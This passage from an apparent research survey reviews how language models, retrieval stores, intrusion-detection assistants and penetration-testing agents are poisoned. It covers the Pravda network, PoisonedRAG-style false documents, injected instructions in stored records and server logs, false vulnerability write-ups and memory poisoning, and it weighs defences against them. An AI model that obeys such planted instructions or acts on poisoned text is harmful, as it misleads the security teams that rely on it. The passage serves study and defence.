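The best-known suspected attempt to poison language models through the open web is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian propaganda. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that its 150 sites collect material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and produce none of their own. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, which its researchers call "LLM grooming". This purpose is an inference, and the researchers' article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, describes influencing chatbots as the network's "potential intent".

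A month later, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to questions about them. News reports attributed this to poisoned training data. Meduza's article was headlined *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), but the NewsGuard statement it quotes refers to "retrieved data".

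Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a chatbot that cites a Pravda page probably found it in a search. The citation is no evidence that the page was in its training data. A better test would be to ask the questions with web search switched off and compare the answers with those of a model whose developers had removed the network's pages before training. Outsiders cannot make that comparison with a commercial model.

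In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. An article from the University of Technology Sydney (2025) reports that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. Alyukov and colleagues found little evidence of grooming, and think chatbots refer to these sites when there is a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published little. The university's article also describes an informal test in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's claims.

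The two rates are not directly comparable, because the questions differed and the audit was small. The audit also can't rule out that some of the text reached a training set without any visible effect. A data void would help an attacker in both search and training, since a false page would have little competition. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) also discusses data voids as a target for states that want to influence chatbots. The Pravda network is therefore good evidence that somebody can spread a lot of propaganda where chatbots will find it, but not that the propaganda has changed the weights of a commercial model.

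### Filtering the data and repairing the model

Developers already filter web text, mainly to remove spam, repetition and poor writing, but these filters do not check facts. In tests by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments, so the poisoned pages were only slightly more likely to fail. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks, which are the easiest to notice, but left about two-thirds of the false claims in place.

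Graf and colleagues suggest that developers separate comments from the main text of a page, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and look for text that appeared between one crawl and the next. They did not test these measures. Looking for newly added text could be hard to use in threat intelligence, where most useful text is new. For smaller specialised models, *SCOUT* (2025) proposes filtering out malicious samples before fine-tuning, when the dataset is small enough for the defender to examine closely.

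Defenders can also check what the model writes. Alber and colleagues compared medical output with relationships stored in a knowledge graph and caught 91.9% of the harmful passages. About one in five of the passages they flagged was harmless. A security team could similarly check output against a threat graph, provided nobody has poisoned the graph too.

If a model has been trained on poisoned text, the developer can retrain it without that text or adjust its weights to remove the text's effect, which researchers call machine unlearning. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on an image classifier with poisoned training data. The results varied a lot with the type of attack, even though the testers gave each method the exact set of poisoned images.

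A real defender would probably find only some of the poison. *Delta-Influence* (2024) notes that earlier work had already identified this difficulty. Missed poison also affects full retraining, because any left in the data puts the trigger back into the new model. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) presents an unlearning method for this situation. It removed triggers more effectively than an earlier method and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. A trigger is a narrower target than a false claim, which a model may have learned in many wordings and may use in answers to other questions.

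Tian and Rizoiu tried two simpler repairs on language models with false capitals. Further training on text that left out the affected countries did not help, and in one study the number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals restored the direct answers, and in one version of the experiment the models then preferred the true capital at least 96% of the time. But when these models played the game, they found the true capital only 10.8% of the time, slightly less than the 12.5% expected from guessing. Clean models given the same extra training scored 88.4%.

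The repaired models rarely chose the false capital, but their yes-or-no answers had become close to random. The repair had removed the falsehood from direct answers without restoring the ability to use the true fact. These models had been poisoned with false statements that replaced the true ones. When the training data contained both, game accuracy after repair was 82.7%, down from 88.8%. An attacker on the open web can usually add false pages but not delete true ones, so this milder result is probably closer to that of a real attack. These repair tests used few runs, and some unpoisoned models also lost the ability to play after the same extra training.

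## False documents retrieved by an intrusion-detection assistant

An attacker can attack a retrieval-augmented assistant without changing its training data by planting false documents in the store it reads. When researchers poisoned the stores of intrusion-detection assistants, the assistants gave vaguer advice and mislabelled more traffic.

### From a burst of traffic to an explanation

*RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework* (Ikbarieh, Aryal and Gupta, 2025) studies an assistant that explains events on networks of connected devices, such as cameras, sensors and industrial controllers. One such event might be a machine on a factory network starting to send tiny packets to hundreds of ports on another.

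A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, uses measurements of the traffic to assign a label such as "port scanning". The system then fetches a short description of that attack and the specifications of the device that will apply the fix from its store. ChatGPT-5 Thinking uses the label, the measurements and the fetched text to explain what is happening and suggest countermeasures.

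In other designs, the language model assigns the label. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns each connection into a line of text, retrieves the five most similar past connections with their labels, and prompts the model to classify the new one. False text can therefore change the label, whereas in the factory example it can change only the explanation, because the random forest never reads the store.

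### Getting retrieved, and changing the answer

The idea behind these attacks comes from *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which sets out two conditions that a false document must meet. The search component must include it among the few documents it passes to the language model (the retrieval condition), and the model must give the attacker's answer when it reads the document (the generation condition).

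To see how an attacker meets the retrieval condition, suppose an analyst asks why the mail server sends data to Brass Kettle's address every night. The assistant retrieves three documents. The embeddings below are invented and have two dimensions and a length of 1, so the cosine is just the sum of the products:

```
question                             (0.80, 0.60)   score
report on Brass Kettle's thefts      (0.60, 0.80)   0.96
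list of hostile addresses            (0.96, 0.28)   0.94
guide to spotting data theft         (0.28, 0.96)   0.80
false page on a backup service       (0.00, 1.00)   0.60
```

The false page ranks fourth, so the model never receives it. The attacker then copies the question to the top of the page. If the new embedding were the average of the two parts' embeddings, rescaled to length 1, it would be (0.45, 0.89) and the score would be 0.89. The false page would rank third and displace the guide. Real embedding models do more than average the parts, but copying the question works on them too.

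The model still receives two genuine documents that identify the address as hostile, and it may rely on them. Zou and colleagues made this less likely by planting five false texts for each question in systems that retrieved five texts. They used GPT-4 to write texts of about 30 words, then added the question to each. The attacker knew the question but could not see the document store or query the target model.

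The table shows the results for 100 general-knowledge questions and a store of 2.7 million Wikipedia texts. The language model was Google's PaLM 2:

| Planted text | Share of retrieved texts that were planted | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| False text only | 48% | 69% |
| Question and false text | 96% | 97% |

Repeating the question in a document gets it retrieved but doesn't supply a false claim for the model to reproduce. On another set of questions, the false text succeeded every time without the question in front, so well-written false text may be retrieved without repeating the question.

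The 97% result comes from a model that was given almost nothing but false texts. It doesn't show that one false document would determine the answer when retrieved alongside four genuine ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) addresses this harder case with an attack that plants a single text per question, and reports better results than earlier attacks.

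### Rewording the descriptions of attacks

In November 2025, Ikbarieh and colleagues poisoned the store of attack descriptions used by the assistant for connected devices, replacing individual words with near-synonyms so that the text still read naturally. To choose the words, they trained a small classifier to recognise 18 attacks from their descriptions, then swapped words until the classifier named the wrong attack. Five substitutions were enough for port scanning, including "interfaces" for "ports". They used the small classifier because they could not inspect the larger model, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, which they expected the same wording to confuse.

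They then overwrote the original descriptions, so the assistant could retrieve only the altered versions. This requires write access to the store, which someone who can only publish a blog would not have.

ChatGPT-5 Thinking answered questions about 28 classes of attack from two public datasets, Edge-IIoTset and CICIoT2023, first with the original descriptions and then with the altered ones. Human experts and eight language models scored the answers out of ten, for understanding of the attack, practical countermeasures, technical depth and clarity:

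| Dataset | Scored by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoTset | Human experts | 9.73 | 8.69 |
| Edge-IIoTset | Language models | 9.85 | 9.23 |
| CICIoT2023 | Human experts | 9.67 | 8.43 |
| CICIoT2023 | Language models | 9.69 | 8.62 |

The altered description of port scanning did modest damage. The model still identified the network probing and recommended firewall rules and automatic blocking. But it wrote about exposed interfaces and left out a tool for detecting port scans and some of the configuration code. The experts lowered the score from 10 to 8.

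The label stayed correct because it came from the random forest and appeared in the prompt. A team that followed the weaker advice might take longer to stop the scan, but it would know what type of attack it faced. It would also have time to question the advice, which it might not have with an agent that acts on what it retrieves.

### How far the scores can be trusted

The experts and the language models both rated the answers worse after the attack, but their ratings are not independent checks. The experts were the researchers themselves, and the paper describes no step to hide from them which answer was which. Each model judge received both answers in one prompt, and the prompt template lists the pre-attack answer first, so any bias toward the first answer would have produced part of the gap. The judges also received the original description, so they may have rated an answer higher for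 repeating the description's vocabulary, even if it was no more useful.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 and Falcon H1 gave full marks to the unpoisoned answers on both datasets. Those scores could only stay the same or fall, so random variation would look like damage from the poisoning.

The judges may still be right that the answers got worse, since the omissions in the port-scanning answer are real. The size of the drop is much less certain, and the judges estimated a smaller drop than the researchers did on both datasets. Two simple checks would be to swap the order of the answers and to score pairs in which both answers used the original description, which would show how much scores differ without any poison.

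Short factual answers are easier to score than a page of security advice, which has no single phrase to search for. When Zou and colleagues scored short answers by searching each reply for the attacker's answer, the success rates were within eight percentage points of those they got by reading the replies themselves.

### Errors without an attacker

Language models also make mistakes on unpoisoned threat reports. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral on 350 real reports averaging about 3,000 words each. Most earlier tests had used sentences or short paragraphs.

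Without examples or extra training, the models found 87% to 90% of the CVE identifiers they were supposed to extract, but only 67% to 72% of those they returned were correct. Real reports often mention other groups and older attacks for comparison, and Mezzi and colleagues think the models confused these with the attack in question. Fine-tuning made many of the results worse.

The researchers then repeated each task ten times, with settings that should keep the output as constant as possible. For extraction, the intervals around the scores were at most two percentage points wide, so inconsistency was a much smaller problem than the models' errors. The models were less consistent when they had to recall facts about a group without a report. For one model, the interval for the share of exploited CVEs it could name ran from 19% to 25%.

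The models' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 90% of the answers to which it assigns a 90% probability. GPT-4o's probabilities for the CVEs it extracted differed from its accuracy by an average of 28 percentage points. A team that automatically accepts confident answers would therefore let many errors through.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The study still shows why a poisoning experiment needs repeated runs on clean documents. Ikbarieh and colleagues compared a single pair of answers for each attack, so they cannot distinguish a small effect of the poison from ordinary variation between runs.

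### Relabelled records and planted instructions

In their August 2026 study, Apurba and colleagues tested their assistant without false documents, and its baseline score was low. Its store held 2,000 records of past connections, 200 for each of nine types of attack and 200 for harmless traffic. Mistral 7B, a small open model, had to assign one of these ten labels to each of 499 new connections. Its macro-F₁, the average of the F₁ scores for the ten labels, was 0.27. XGBoost, a conventional classifier, scored 0.68 on the same connections. The researchers recommend using the assistant alongside such a classifier, mainly for its explanations.

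The researchers poisoned the store by copying attack records, changing each copy's label to "benign" and adding the copies to the store. The description of the traffic stayed the same, so a copy matched a new attack as closely as the genuine record did.

Their defence calculates penalties for each retrieved record and moves suspicious records down the list without deleting them. It has three parts:

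- A similarity check penalises records that have little in common with the new connection.
- A label check compares the record's embedding with the average position of each class.
- An instruction check looks for phrases typical of prompt injection.

If a record lies closest to the average of a class other than its stated label, the label check sets the penalty at (d − m)/d, apart from a tiny constant, where d is the distance to the average for the stated label and m is the distance to the nearest average. For example, a port scan relabelled "benign" that lies 0.8 from the benign average and 0.2 from the scanning average gets a penalty of 0.75. The system multiplies the total penalty by 0.3 and subtracts the result from the record's retrieval score, so this penalty lowers the score by 0.225.

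The defence did not raise the scores under poisoning:

| Poisoned records, relative to the store | Macro-F₁ without defence | Macro-F₁ with defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

Apurba and colleagues emphasise "recovery", which is the defended assistant's score divided by the undefended assistant's score without poison. Recovery falls from 1.00 at 1% poison to 0.57 at 30%. But the undefended assistant kept 0.62 of its clean score at 30%, so the defence gave no benefit at that level. At 1%, the defence raised the score slightly, by about as much as it did with no poison.

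They also tested the parts separately, on one of their three random samples:

| Defence | Macro-F₁ at 10% poison | Macro-F₁ at 30% poison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.222 | 0.170 |
| Similarity check only | 0.222 | 0.170 |
| Label check only | 0.210 | 0.153 |
| Instruction check only | 0.222 | 0.174 |
| Similarity and label checks | 0.210 | 0.153 |
| All three | 0.210 | 0.155 |

The label check changed the results more than any other part, but it made them worse, even though the abstract calls it the main contributor to robustness. The researchers explain that moving one record down can also displace useful honest records. The classes probably also overlap a lot, which would make the label check penalise many honest records. In a separate test, only 19% of connections had a record of the right class among the five retrieved. A simpler filter that discarded records below a fixed similarity did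 even worse, scoring 0.188 at 1% poison.

The paper does not count the honest records that the defence moved down. It reports a false-positive rate of 7.5% on clean traffic, which rose at 30% poison to 8.3% without the defence and 8.4% with it. This rate does not show how often harmless traffic raised an alarm, because the researchers pooled all ten labels. Each connection therefore has nine possible false positives, and a wrong label produces only one of them. Multiplying the rate by nine gives the share of wrong labels, about 67% on clean traffic and 76% at 30% poison with the defence.

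The language model took nearly all of the 1.9 seconds spent on each connection, while the defence took only about 5 milliseconds.

Apurba and colleagues acknowledge that a store with so many poisoned records is an extreme case. When they added only one or two, the scores did not change. They attribute this to the unpoisoned records retrieved alongside the poisoned ones. A simpler explanation is that one record among 2,000 seldom appears in the results for 499 varied connections. An attacker who wants to hide one particular kind of connection could make the record much more similar to it.

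In another test, the researchers added a sentence to one retrieved record to make the model answer "benign". The table shows how often the sentence changed the label, both when the model read four honest records as well and when it read only the altered one. The last two columns give macro-F₁ with five records:

| Added text | Labels changed, five records | Labels changed, one record | F₁ without defence | F₁ with defence |
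|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake system command | 1.3% | 55% | 0.230 | 0.185 |
| Note that analysts had verified the traffic | 0.6% | 45% | 0.258 | 0.267 |
| Fake administrator's order | 2.4% | 55% | 0.240 | 0.161 |
| Request to disregard signs of attack | 1.7% | 52% | 0.238 | 0.174 |
| Hidden comment | 0.7% | 35% | 0.256 | 0.261 |

Four genuine records protected the assistant far better than the defence did. Reordering has no effect when there is only one record. With five records, the defence lowered the score for the three most blatant texts. Some of the phrases it searches for are taken directly from the test sentences, so it may miss instructions that are worded differently.

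### Counting votes and filtering documents

In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a defence, RobustRAG, on the protection that honest documents provide. The system splits the retrieved passages into small groups, has the language model answer from each group separately, and then combines the answers. Because the groups are kept separate, a false passage can corrupt only the answer from its own group.

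The simplest way to combine answers from separate passages is a vote. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages, one of which the attacker controls, and produces an answer from each. Of the nine genuine passages, six lead to the answer "port scan", two to "backup" and one to no answer. "Port scan" leads by four votes and the attacker controls only one, so "port scan" wins whatever the false passage contains. In general, an answer is safe if its lead among the genuine passages is larger than the number of false ones.

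Free-text answers need an extra step, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Everest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and keeps those that appear in enough of the answers. The model then writes a final answer from those keywords without seeing the passages.

On one set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that up to a set number of false passages would not make the answer wrong, even if the attacker knew the defence. They focused on cases such as one false passage in ten. In practical tests, the success rate of attacks fell from over 90% to about 10%.

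RobustRAG's guarantee requires more useful honest passages than false ones. The assistant that Ikbarieh and colleagues attacked had only one description for each attack, so it could not take a vote among several passages. A newly published vulnerability may have one honest report and five fakes. RobustRAG also counts copies of the same claim as separate votes, whereas ranking by source credibility could give them less weight.

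*TrustRAG* (2025) filters out suspicious documents and compares the rest with what the model learned in training. In one of its tests with Llama 3.1 8B, the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 3% and the share of correct answers rose from 3% to 73%.

In *TRIS* (September 2026), Munir, Ononto and colleagues described a defence with three filters. One groups the retrieved documents into clusters, using a different embedding model from the search component, and keeps the largest cluster. Another discards documents whose opening words nearly repeat the question, as those in PoisonedRAG do. The last asks a language model for its own answer and removes documents that strongly contradict that answer without evidence of a genuine update. Because this last filter is slow, the recommended set-up uses it only when the other two disagree.

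They compared the defences on three sets of general questions, with five false documents for each question. Each cell gives the attack's success rate, then the share of correct answers:

| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% / 33% | 87% / 13% | 64% / 32% |
| RobustRAG | 2% / 63% | 1% / 5% | 5% / 76% |
| TrustRAG | 2% / 74% | 11% / 57% | 20% / 60% |
| TRIS | 3% / 74% | 14% / 58% | 4% / 76% |

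RobustRAG's 5% on HotpotQA, where answers draw on more than one document, is misleading because Munir and colleagues used their own simplified version with a poor setting. After they adjusted it, RobustRAG answered 67% of questions correctly and the attack succeeded 3% of the time. Both results are better than those of TRIS, but they come from only 30 questions. When they also switched on TrustRAG's comparison with the model's own knowledge, which the table leaves out, they could no longer distinguish its performance from that of TRIS. They withdrew their claim that TRIS is better against attackers who adapt. TRIS is clearly more efficient, since its two fast filters need only one call to the language model, while RobustRAG needed more than 30.

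An attacker can get past the filter on opening words by rephrasing the question. Nearly all the false documents still reached the top 50, and the attack had a 32% success rate on Natural Questions against the two fast filters. Adding the check against the model's own knowledge cut that rate to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%, but took another 16 to 19 seconds per question.

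That check is of little use for new threats, because the model has no information about them. In a test on ten recent events, it abstained every time. This is the right way to fail, since the check discarded no legitimate documents, but it leaves only the two fast filters to catch false ones.

TRIS also needs a long list of retrieved documents. Five false documents are a small minority among 50. When only five documents were retrieved, the attack succeeded in 85% to 93% of cases, because the clusters were unreliable and the false documents could fill the whole list. The assistant that Apurba and colleagues built retrieves five records, so its designers could not simply add TRIS to it. No test of RobustRAG or TRIS used security documents, where even genuine reports conflict and change.

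### Text that attackers write into logs

Besides planting reference documents that misdescribe a type of attack, an attacker can put false text into the evidence of a particular attack. A web server's log commonly records the page each visitor requests and the name the visitor's browser gives, both of which the visitor controls. An attacker could replace the browser name with a false statement that the traffic is part of an authorised security test, or with an instruction to an AI assistant to close the case.

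False text that an attacker plants in a server log is easily retrieved, because an assistant investigating the attack has to read that log. The attacker doesn't need to guess a question, imitate a threat report or wait for a crawler. Checking the text's source would not expose it, because the log is from the company's own server and correctly records what the attacker sent, even though the claim inside it is false. Voting also helps less, because the attacker can send the same claim in a thousand requests.

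A false log entry mainly affects the investigation of one incident, while a false reference document can affect every question on its subject. This difference disappears if the assistant keeps old cases as examples, because a false entry that the team once filed as harmless can then mislead the assistant about the next attack.

There is little direct evidence on how well this works. Both intrusion-detection assistants received new traffic as measurements, such as packet counts and durations, which cannot contain sentences. Apurba and colleagues planted their instructions in stored records instead. The closest result on altered evidence comes from the ROAR attack on a threat graph, where changing analysts' observations of the malware did more damage than planting false facts.

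A designer could give the language model only the log fields that the server measures, such as the time and the number of bytes, and withhold those that outsiders can write. But the withheld fields often contain the attack. An SQL injection attempt, for example, may be visible only in the requested URL, so an assistant that never reads that field would miss it.

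## Security agents that follow false vulnerability write-ups

The intrusion-detection assistants produced labels and advice, and people decided what to do with them. Other security agents plan, run commands and act on the results themselves, so a false document can change what they do. *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) tested this with agents that look for ways to exploit software. A single false write-up could make an agent give up on a real vulnerability or pursue an attack that could not work, mostly when the agent had no other evidence on the question.

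### Handing over a false write-up, or letting the agent find it

These agents do the work of a penetration tester, who tries to break into a system with its owner's permission. A security team could use one to find out which of its servers an intruder could get into. If the agent wrongly concludes that a flaw is harmless, the team may delay fixing it.

Park and colleagues built an agent that can search 8,651 security write-ups, in which people explain how they exploited a flaw. The search combines keyword matching with embeddings. The researchers then wrote false write-ups, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. These looked like ordinary accounts from somebody who had solved the problem and contained no instructions to the agent, but each made a false claim, typically about software whose code the agent did not have.

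The agents worked on two kinds of target:

- Eleven capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program. They came from Dreamhack, a training site whose challenges people mostly discuss in Korean.
- Eleven real vulnerabilities with CVE numbers. Three were well documented, including Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used logging library. The other eight became public after the models' training data ended.

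The researchers also list three control exercises from PortSwigger, a site with many public solutions, but give no separate results for them. They tested two generations of Anthropic's Claude, Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, and repeated some tests on GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

In one set of tests, the researchers gave the agent the false write-up together with the challenge's code, to test whether it accepts the write-up once it has read it. In the other set, which they call end-to-end, they put the false write-up into a private copy of the store and left the agent to search, read and use its tools. They removed correct write-ups from the store when they needed the false one to be the only evidence.

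The main measure is the poison adoption rate, the share of runs in which the agent's strategy depends on a claim found only in the poisoned document. A run counts if the agent abandons the real flaw because of the false claim, but not if it repeats the claim and still attacks the real flaw.

### What the agents did

The researchers gave both Claude models the false write-ups for the eleven challenges. Both models rejected some of the write-ups and adopted others, while a third group misled only the older model. The paper does not say how many write-ups were in each group.

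For nine of the challenges, the researchers compared models from different companies in conditions where the false write-up had no competition. Claude adopted the false claim in all five challenges listed for it, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini did so in all nine. These were selected cases, and Claude had rejected some of the false write-ups in the main test, so the results do not show that the attack always works on such challenges.

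The nine cases ended in three kinds of failure:

- In four, the agent dismissed a real vulnerability because the write-up claimed that practical obstacles made it useless. The researchers call this false negative induction.
- In three, the agent accepted that there was a problem but went after a different attack that did not exist or did not work (target deflection).
- In two, the agent identified the right type of vulnerability but used faulty steps to exploit it (reasoning corruption).

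For a team checking its own servers, the dismissed vulnerability is probably the most dangerous of these, because nobody has a reason to recheck a server that was reported safe. A failed attack may at least lead somebody to look again.

In the end-to-end tests, it was seldom hard to get the false write-up in front of the agent. The write-up ranked at or near the top of the search results in the successful cases, and when the attack failed, the agent had often read the write-up and rejected it. The agent ignored a false claim about SQLite, a small database program, after finding code in the challenge that contradicted it. Another false claim concerned how glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, interprets certain internet addresses. Nothing in the challenge's code showed whether this claim was true, and the agent followed the write-up.

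The results for the real vulnerabilities, all with Opus 4.6, divide sharply:

| Vulnerabilities | Software | False claims adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Well documented | Jenkins, Log4j, Spring | 0 of 3 |
| Recent | React Server Components, SharePoint, n8n, Oracle E-Business Suite, WSUS, OpenSSL, Apache Tika | 7 of 7 |
| Recent | Redis | 0 of 1 |

Severity does not explain the difference, since all eleven vulnerabilities scored between 8.8 and 10 on CVSS, the standard ten-point scale, and Log4Shell has the maximum score. Redis, a database, is the exception among the recent cases. An earlier model generation had accepted the false claim about it, but Opus 4.6 rejected it and cited specific details of how Redis confines the scripts it runs.

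### The verification boundary and information monopoly

Park and colleagues explain these results by what the agent can use to refute a claim. They write S for the material in front of the agent, such as source code and configuration files, and K for what the model learned in training. A claim then belongs to one of three classes:

```
code-verifiable:       S is enough to confirm or refute it
knowledge-verifiable:  S is not enough, but K allows a reliable judgement
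runtime-dependent:     neither S nor K is enough
```

Suppose a false write-up says that Brass Kettle's attack on the mail server no longer works because the server now rejects overlong messages. If the agent has the server's code and the code contains no such check, the claim is code-verifiable. If the code is missing but the model knows the program well, the claim is knowledge-verifiable. If the check is supposedly in a separate library that the agent has no copy of and the model knows little about, the claim is runtime-dependent. Somebody would then have to inspect the installed version or send the server a long message to check the claim.

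The researchers use the term "verification boundary" for the line between claims an agent can refute and claims it has to take on trust. They found that agents almost never adopted code-verifiable claims, sometimes adopted knowledge-verifiable ones, and almost always adopted runtime-dependent ones. A model with more knowledge can refute some claims that a weaker model can't, as happened with Redis, but it still doesn't give the agent access to a missing library.

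The paper's other idea is information monopoly, which occurs when the false document is the only evidence on a question that the system can reach. Under a full monopoly, the agents consistently adopted runtime-dependent claims. They did so less often when they had some competing evidence, and never when they had strong evidence from code or training. The paper gives no figures for the case with some competing evidence.

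False write-ups are most likely to be the only ones available in the first days after a vulnerability becomes public, before the vendor and independent researchers have published much. This is also when teams most need outside information. Fake exploits for React2Shell, the React flaw among the seven, circulated publicly.

### Does the explanation hold up?

The seven-out-of-seven result comes partly from how the researchers sorted the cases. According to their table, they classified each CVE by the evidence available for the claim and by whether the agent adopted it. They say the Redis claim moved from runtime-dependent to knowledge-verifiable because the newer model rejected it. If rejected claims leave the runtime-dependent class, its adoption rate will always be near 100%. A fairer test would have people classify the claims before any agent sees them.

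Dividing the vulnerabilities into well-documented and recent ones avoids this problem because the division doesn't depend on the results. Opus 4.6 adopted seven of eight false claims about recent vulnerabilities and none of three about well-documented ones. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.02), but the true rates could be far from 88% and 0%. The researchers chose the cases and wrote the false claims themselves, and the paper does not report how many times they ran each case.

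The comparison also fits a simpler explanation: models are harder to mislead about subjects they know well. One of the false claims about Log4Shell concerned protections in the Java runtime, so it was no easier to check in code than the claims about recent flaws. The model seems to have rejected it because Log4Shell appears so often in its training data. The CVE results support the part of the theory about knowledge, but are weaker evidence on whether runtime claims are special.

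None of the agents tried to inspect an exact version or run a test, so the label "runtime-dependent" reflects what these agents did as much as what an agent could do. SQLite and glibc are open source, and an agent with a command line could install a copy and test the disputed behaviour. In the CVE tests, the agents may have had nothing to run, because the paper describes claims that the CVE description could not settle and mentions no running copy of the software. Park and colleagues accept that some of these claims may become easier to refute if future agents learn to test software reliably.

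The SQLite challenge does not fit the theory well. The researchers list its false claim as runtime-dependent, and all three models adopted it when it had no competition. Yet in the end-to-end test, the agent used the challenge's own code to reject the claim, so the claim should count as code-verifiable. Perhaps this agent, which had tools, read files that the other agents did not. If so, the outcome depends on both whether the evidence exists and whether an agent looks for it.

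The information monopolies were also partly artificial, since the researchers withheld correct write-ups in some runs. This is a reasonable way to test the effects of a monopoly, but it doesn't show how often one occurs. The Dreamhack challenges come closer to a natural case because little has been written about them in English, but language models can read Korean, so adding the Korean write-ups to the store might end the monopoly.

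The paper does not report how often the agents solved the same challenges without a false write-up. If they would have failed some of those challenges anyway, the adoption rate overstates the harm caused by the false write-ups.

### Making the agent sort its claims, and giving it more sources

Park and colleagues tested two defences. One was verification prompting, in which the agent is told to separate claims it can check against the material at hand from claims that are unsupported or depend on running software. They tried this on five challenges with runtime-dependent claims, including the ones about SQLite and glibc. The adoption rate was 100% in all five without the instruction, and fell to 0% in four and about 0% in the fifth with it.

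Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues, by contrast, found that telling models to verify all tool results had no effect when a code graph contained false data. The more specific instruction here made the agent label each claim before using it. The agents could also consult the challenge's source code after setting the false claim aside. Without source code, an agent can mark a claim as unverified and still not know the right answer. The researchers do not report testing the prompt on the seven recent CVEs, where this is more likely to happen. They also give no figures for true claims about runtime behaviour, which an agent following the instruction might set aside too.

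The other defence, multi-source retrieval, has the agent fetch and compare several documents. The researchers report that this substantially reduced adoption of false write-ups when correct documents existed, but they give no numbers. It fails when there are no correct documents to find. An attacker could also publish several false write-ups that agree with each other, although the researchers did not test this.

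If the agent could use only established sources, it would learn of some new flaws later. Park and colleagues recommend that when a plan rests mainly on one claim the agent cannot check, the agent should treat the plan as provisional and look for more evidence or ask a person before acting. They did not measure how often this would interrupt the agent's work.

### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the *Poisoned Playbooks* tests on models released since then, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but two related experiments provide some evidence of how newer models might behave.

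In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) planted one false document per question in a store of general-knowledge texts and compared five ways of writing it. They used only questions that the system answered correctly without the false document, so the genuine evidence was usually available. GPT-5.5 still gave the attacker's answer in 29% to 91% of cases, depending on the attack and the set of questions. The most effective attack on GPT-5.5 presented the false answer as a recent update, much like the false reports of changed methods that worked on threat graphs.

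They tested the defences on other models. The table gives the success rate of the update attack on one set of 100 questions, with no defence, with instructions to be sceptical of retrieved text, and with RobustRAG's voting across separate passages:

| Model | No defence | Sceptical instructions | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 74% | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 41% | 13% |
| GPT-5-mini | 83% | 24% | 15% |
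| GPT-5.2 | 82% | 20% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60% | 16% | 6% |

The sceptical instructions hardly helped the small, older Mistral model but worked well on the newer ones. Some attacks still succeeded against each defence, even though these questions have well-known answers. The attack success rates may be too high, because Zhurekbay and colleagues counted any reply that contained the attacker's answer as a success, even if the reply mentioned it only to reject it.

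The other experiment looked at what happens when an agent does run a check. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ATOBench*, had GPT-5.5 and four other recent models test a deliberately insecure web shop. In half of the 450 runs, software between the agent and the shop falsified some of the shop's replies, while the vulnerabilities stayed in place. A run counted as a success if the agent found real evidence of the vulnerability and reported it with support from its own records:

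| Vulnerability | Replies falsified | Success with genuine replies | Success with falsified replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | every reply to the usual tests | 44% | 0% |
| Access to another customer's basket | the first two | 45% | 40% |
| Password data in a login token | one | 84% | 59% |

In the SQL injection test, the agents typically took 14 more actions than with genuine replies. A route to real proof remained open, but none of the five models found it. Nineteen of the 75 agents tried a different approach, and the rest mostly repeated themselves or gave up. In the other two tests, the false replies soon stopped, which probably explains much of the difference between the tests.

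A runtime check helps only if the reply is accurate, and a machine that an intruder already controls could give false replies. The false claims in *Poisoned Playbooks* are easier to deal with, because a team can test them on a clean copy of the software, one that the write-up's author has never touched.

### False entries in an agent's own memory

Many agents also keep a memory of notes from earlier sessions. An agent that reads a false claim may save it and retrieve it weeks later as established fact. *MemSentry* (2026) gives the example of an outside message claiming that the security team has approved all traffic from a large block of addresses and wants the alerts suppressed. If the agent stores this claim, it may ignore an intruder from those addresses long after the message arrived.

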